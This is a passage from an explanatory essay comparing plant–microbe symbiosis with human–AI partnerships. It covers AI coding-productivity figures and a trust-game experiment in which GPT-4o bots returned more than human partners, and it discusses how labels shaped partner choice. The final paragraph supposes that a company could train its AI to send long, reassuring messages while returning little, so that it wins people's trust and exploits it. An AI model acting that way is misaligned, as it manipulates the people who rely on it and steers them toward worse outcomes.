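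In another respect, judging contributions is easier between humans and AI, because people can keep records. Dated notes and saved conversations could show what the group told Claude and what Claude added, whereas a pea plant has no record of what each bacterial strain did. The evidence may still be one-sided if the company that runs the model also holds the records.

Measures of AI's contribution to software are similarly ambiguous. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

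Part of this gap is unrelated to sharing, because the amount of code written is a poor measure of benefit, just as the number of nodules on a root is a poor measure of the nitrogen they supply. But releases depend on both the AI systems that write code and the people who review, test and publish it. If releases rise by only 30%, the code may be of little use, or it may be good but waiting for review. A company that judged its AI by releases alone could drop a useful system because its own staff were overloaded. To tell these explanations apart, it could add reviewers to some randomly chosen projects and see whether releases caught up.

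### Choosing between people and bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise the better partner when some candidates are human and some are AI. Its three experiments had 975 participants. In each round, a player called the selector received 10 points and could keep them or invest in one of two candidates. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their replies.

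Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The bots were given the rules but no instructions on how to play. They returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates, and their returns varied less. Their messages were also about two and a half times as long, which gave selectors a clue to which candidates were bots.

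In the first experiment, where nothing identified the bots, selectors chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, which greatly underestimated the bots and somewhat overestimated the humans. Always choosing the candidate with the longer reply would have picked the more profitable one in about 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, selectors picked the more profitable candidate in only 63% of rounds.

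Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the selectors' expectations and found that experience with one kind of candidate changed what selectors expected from the other. A generous return from a bot made them expect more from humans, and a disappointing return from a human made them expect less from bots. Human candidates benefited from the bots' generosity, as a non-fixing strain benefits from the nitrogen-fixing strain in its nodule.

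The cause is different. A pea seems to respond to a nodule's total output, whereas each selector saw at the end of the round exactly what both candidates had decided to return. But the selectors did not learn which kind of candidate to expect similar returns from next time. Labels should help the selectors with this, but a label on a shared nodule would not show how much nitrogen each strain had supplied.

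Labels did help in the second experiment, though not at first. In the opening two rounds, selectors who could see which candidates were bots chose bots only 36% of the time and humans 53%, even though they did not expect bots to return less. By the second half, they chose bots in 54% of rounds and humans in 39%. The most they could have chosen bots, on average, was about 78% of rounds, because two candidates drawn at random from five bots and five humans are both human in two ninths of cases.

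The initial reluctance is consistent with *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, which reports that in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI rather than a human. Labelling can therefore worsen partner choice at first and improve it only later, so people who meet an AI only once may never benefit from the label.

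Human candidates responded to labelled bots by returning less, not more. Over ten rounds, the amount they kept made up for the investments they lost, but in the 18-round third experiment their earnings fell in the second half. Because players were anonymous, a human who returned more improved selectors' opinion of humans in general and received only part of the benefit, which is the same free-rider problem that symbionts sharing a host face.

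In the longer game, selectors without labels eventually chose bots more often than humans, by 50% to 41%, but they also increasingly kept their points. Those with the least accurate expectations were more likely to stop investing. Selectors with labels moved from humans to bots rather than keeping their points. Poor attribution can therefore make people give up on good partners as well as bad ones.

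These results depend on bots that were generous by default. Five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o under the same instructions, but none of the bots in the game could learn or had been designed to win investments. A company that profits when people choose its system could train it to write long, reassuring messages and return little. Selectors who had learned to trust long replies would then choose the wrong partner, and a label that identified it only as a bot would not help them avoid it.
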